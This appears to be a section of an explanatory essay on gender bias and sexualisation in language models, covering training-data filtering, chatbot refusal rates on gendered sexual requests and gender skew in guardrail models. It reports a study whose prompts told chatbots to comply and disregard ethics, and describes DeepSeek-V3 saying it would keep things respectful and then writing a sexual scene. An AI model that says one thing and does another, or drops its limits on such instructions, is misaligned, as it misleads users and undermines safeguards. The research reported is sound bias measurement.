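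The GLIDE experiment is good evidence that filtering can change how often a model depicts women, but weak evidence about sexualisation, because OpenAI does not report whether the filtered model sexualised women less when prompts did not ask for sexual content. The experiment also provides no evidence about whom the model depicts as wanting sex.

The fall in the number of women suggests that a filter could strengthen a language model's masculine default if it removes more text about women than about men. Every stereotype could then score as more masculine, including "men are sexual". Researchers would need to compare the sentences about sex with the new default before concluding that the filter had weakened the link between women and sex.

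Developers may also become less willing to filter out sexualised text if keeping it could improve performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models that train for long enough can benefit from the full Common Crawl, including text that developers usually discard as poor. This finding is about how well models learn, so it doesn't show that sexualised text is harmless.

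### How a remedy can move the score

Even a filter that works as intended could make a model look more biased. If the stereotype about men was only outweighed, weakening the link between women and sex would let it show. In this invented example, filtering changes only the effect of the topic:

| | Topic effect | Desire effect | Total | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.20 | 18% lower |
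| Mild filter | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.00 | No difference |
| Strong filter | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 | 35% higher |

The last column compares sentences about wanting sex with similar sentences about wanting something else. A developer who looked only at the total would choose the mild filter, because it gives a neutral score. The strong filter would seem to create a new bias towards men, although it sexualises women least and leaves the stereotype about men unchanged.

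The outcome would also be evidence about the cause of the reversal. If the model had never learned the stereotype about men, weakening the topic association should bring the score towards zero but not past it. A clearly masculine score after filtering would suggest that the stereotype was already present before filtering, as long as the masculine default had not changed.

Real filters would also remove men's statements of desire, which might weaken the stereotype about men too. They might also remove women's serious writing about desire and so strengthen the stereotype. Developers should measure both the sexualisation of women and the stereotype about men before and after filtering, and decide in advance which one they want to reduce.

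The stereotype about men would then need its own remedy. Adding more text in which women describe their desires in their own terms might help, though this is untested. A translation system could show both the masculine and feminine versions when the original leaves the speaker's gender open. This would let the user choose the right form, but it would not change what the system has learned.

### What refusals reveal

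Chatbots add a further complication, because developers also train them to refuse some sexual requests. *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (Balestri, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o in June 2024 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental in January 2025. Balestri used 16 requests for short tutorials on sexual, violent or drug-related acts, making each one 30 times in separate chats. The instructions also told the chatbot to comply and disregard ethics.

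Nine of the requests were sexual. They formed three sets, each with a neutral version, a version about a man and a version about a woman. The table shows how often the chatbots complied with the gendered versions. The averages cover only these sexual requests.

| Set | ChatGPT-4o, man | ChatGPT-4o, woman | Gemini 2.0, man | Gemini 2.0, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 7% | 60% | 57% |
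| Second | 33% | 20% | 93% | 23% |
| Third | 23% | 0% | 27% | 7% |
| Average | 48% | 9% | 60% | 29% |

Balestri concludes that Gemini had less gender bias. For sexual requests, though, the average gap fell only from 39 to 31 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared in the first set but grew from 13 points to 70 in the second. Repeating a request 30 times gives a better estimate for that request, but three sets are too few to show how either chatbot treats sexual requests in general.

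Balestri's averages by gender also include a violent request, which both chatbots complied with more often when the target was a man (80% against 0% for a woman with ChatGPT-4o, and 93% against 47% with Gemini). The gap on sexual requests may therefore reflect a general reluctance to write about acts done to women rather than a special link between women and sex.

In the sexual requests that Balestri prints, the gendered word refers to the target of the sexual act. One request asks how to have sex with a man but doesn't give the asker's gender. The results therefore come closer to measuring desirability than desire, and they cannot show whether a chatbot expects men or women to want sex.

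It is also unclear which result would be fair. Refusing more sexual requests about women than about men could protect women from objectification, or it could treat their sexuality as more shameful. Balestri notes that complying more often with sexual requests about women may reflect their sexualisation.

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* shows that refusals depend heavily on which company made the model. It sorted 20 role-play requests into four levels, from romantic to graphic, and scored each answer from 0 (complete refusal) to 4 (explicit sexual content). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20. GPT-4o wrote romantic scenes but steered away from more explicit ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more explicit scenes than GPT-4o but refused the graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and sometimes said it would keep things respectful but then wrote a sexual scene. One mildly suggestive request scored 0 with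 Claude, 1 with GPT-4o and 4 with both Gemini and DeepSeek.

Differences this large are more likely to come from company policy than from what the models learned about women and men from the web. All of these chatbots are several generations old, and a company can change its policy without retraining the model.

A refusal does show that the system has classified a request as unacceptable, and that classification can itself depend on gender. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, separate models that check a chatbot's input or output for harmful content:

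| Guardrail | Flagged sentences mentioning men | Flagged sentences mentioning women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 19% | 30% |
| MD-Judge | 31% | 43% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42% | 57% |

These rates are high because at least one training-data filter had already flagged the sentences. The sentences about women may also have been more sexual than those about men, so the guardrails may not have reacted to gender. Changing only the gendered word in each sentence would test this. If "The woman undressed" triggered a guardrail more often than "The man undressed", the guardrail would be treating women's bodies as more sexual than men's.

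Researchers need a task that the chatbot will not refuse to find out what the chatbot itself has learned. For models with public weights, a likelihood test like GEST's avoids refusals because the model doesn't have to write an answer. For commercial chatbots, researchers can use GenderBench's invented characters and publish the number of refusals along with the characters' genders.
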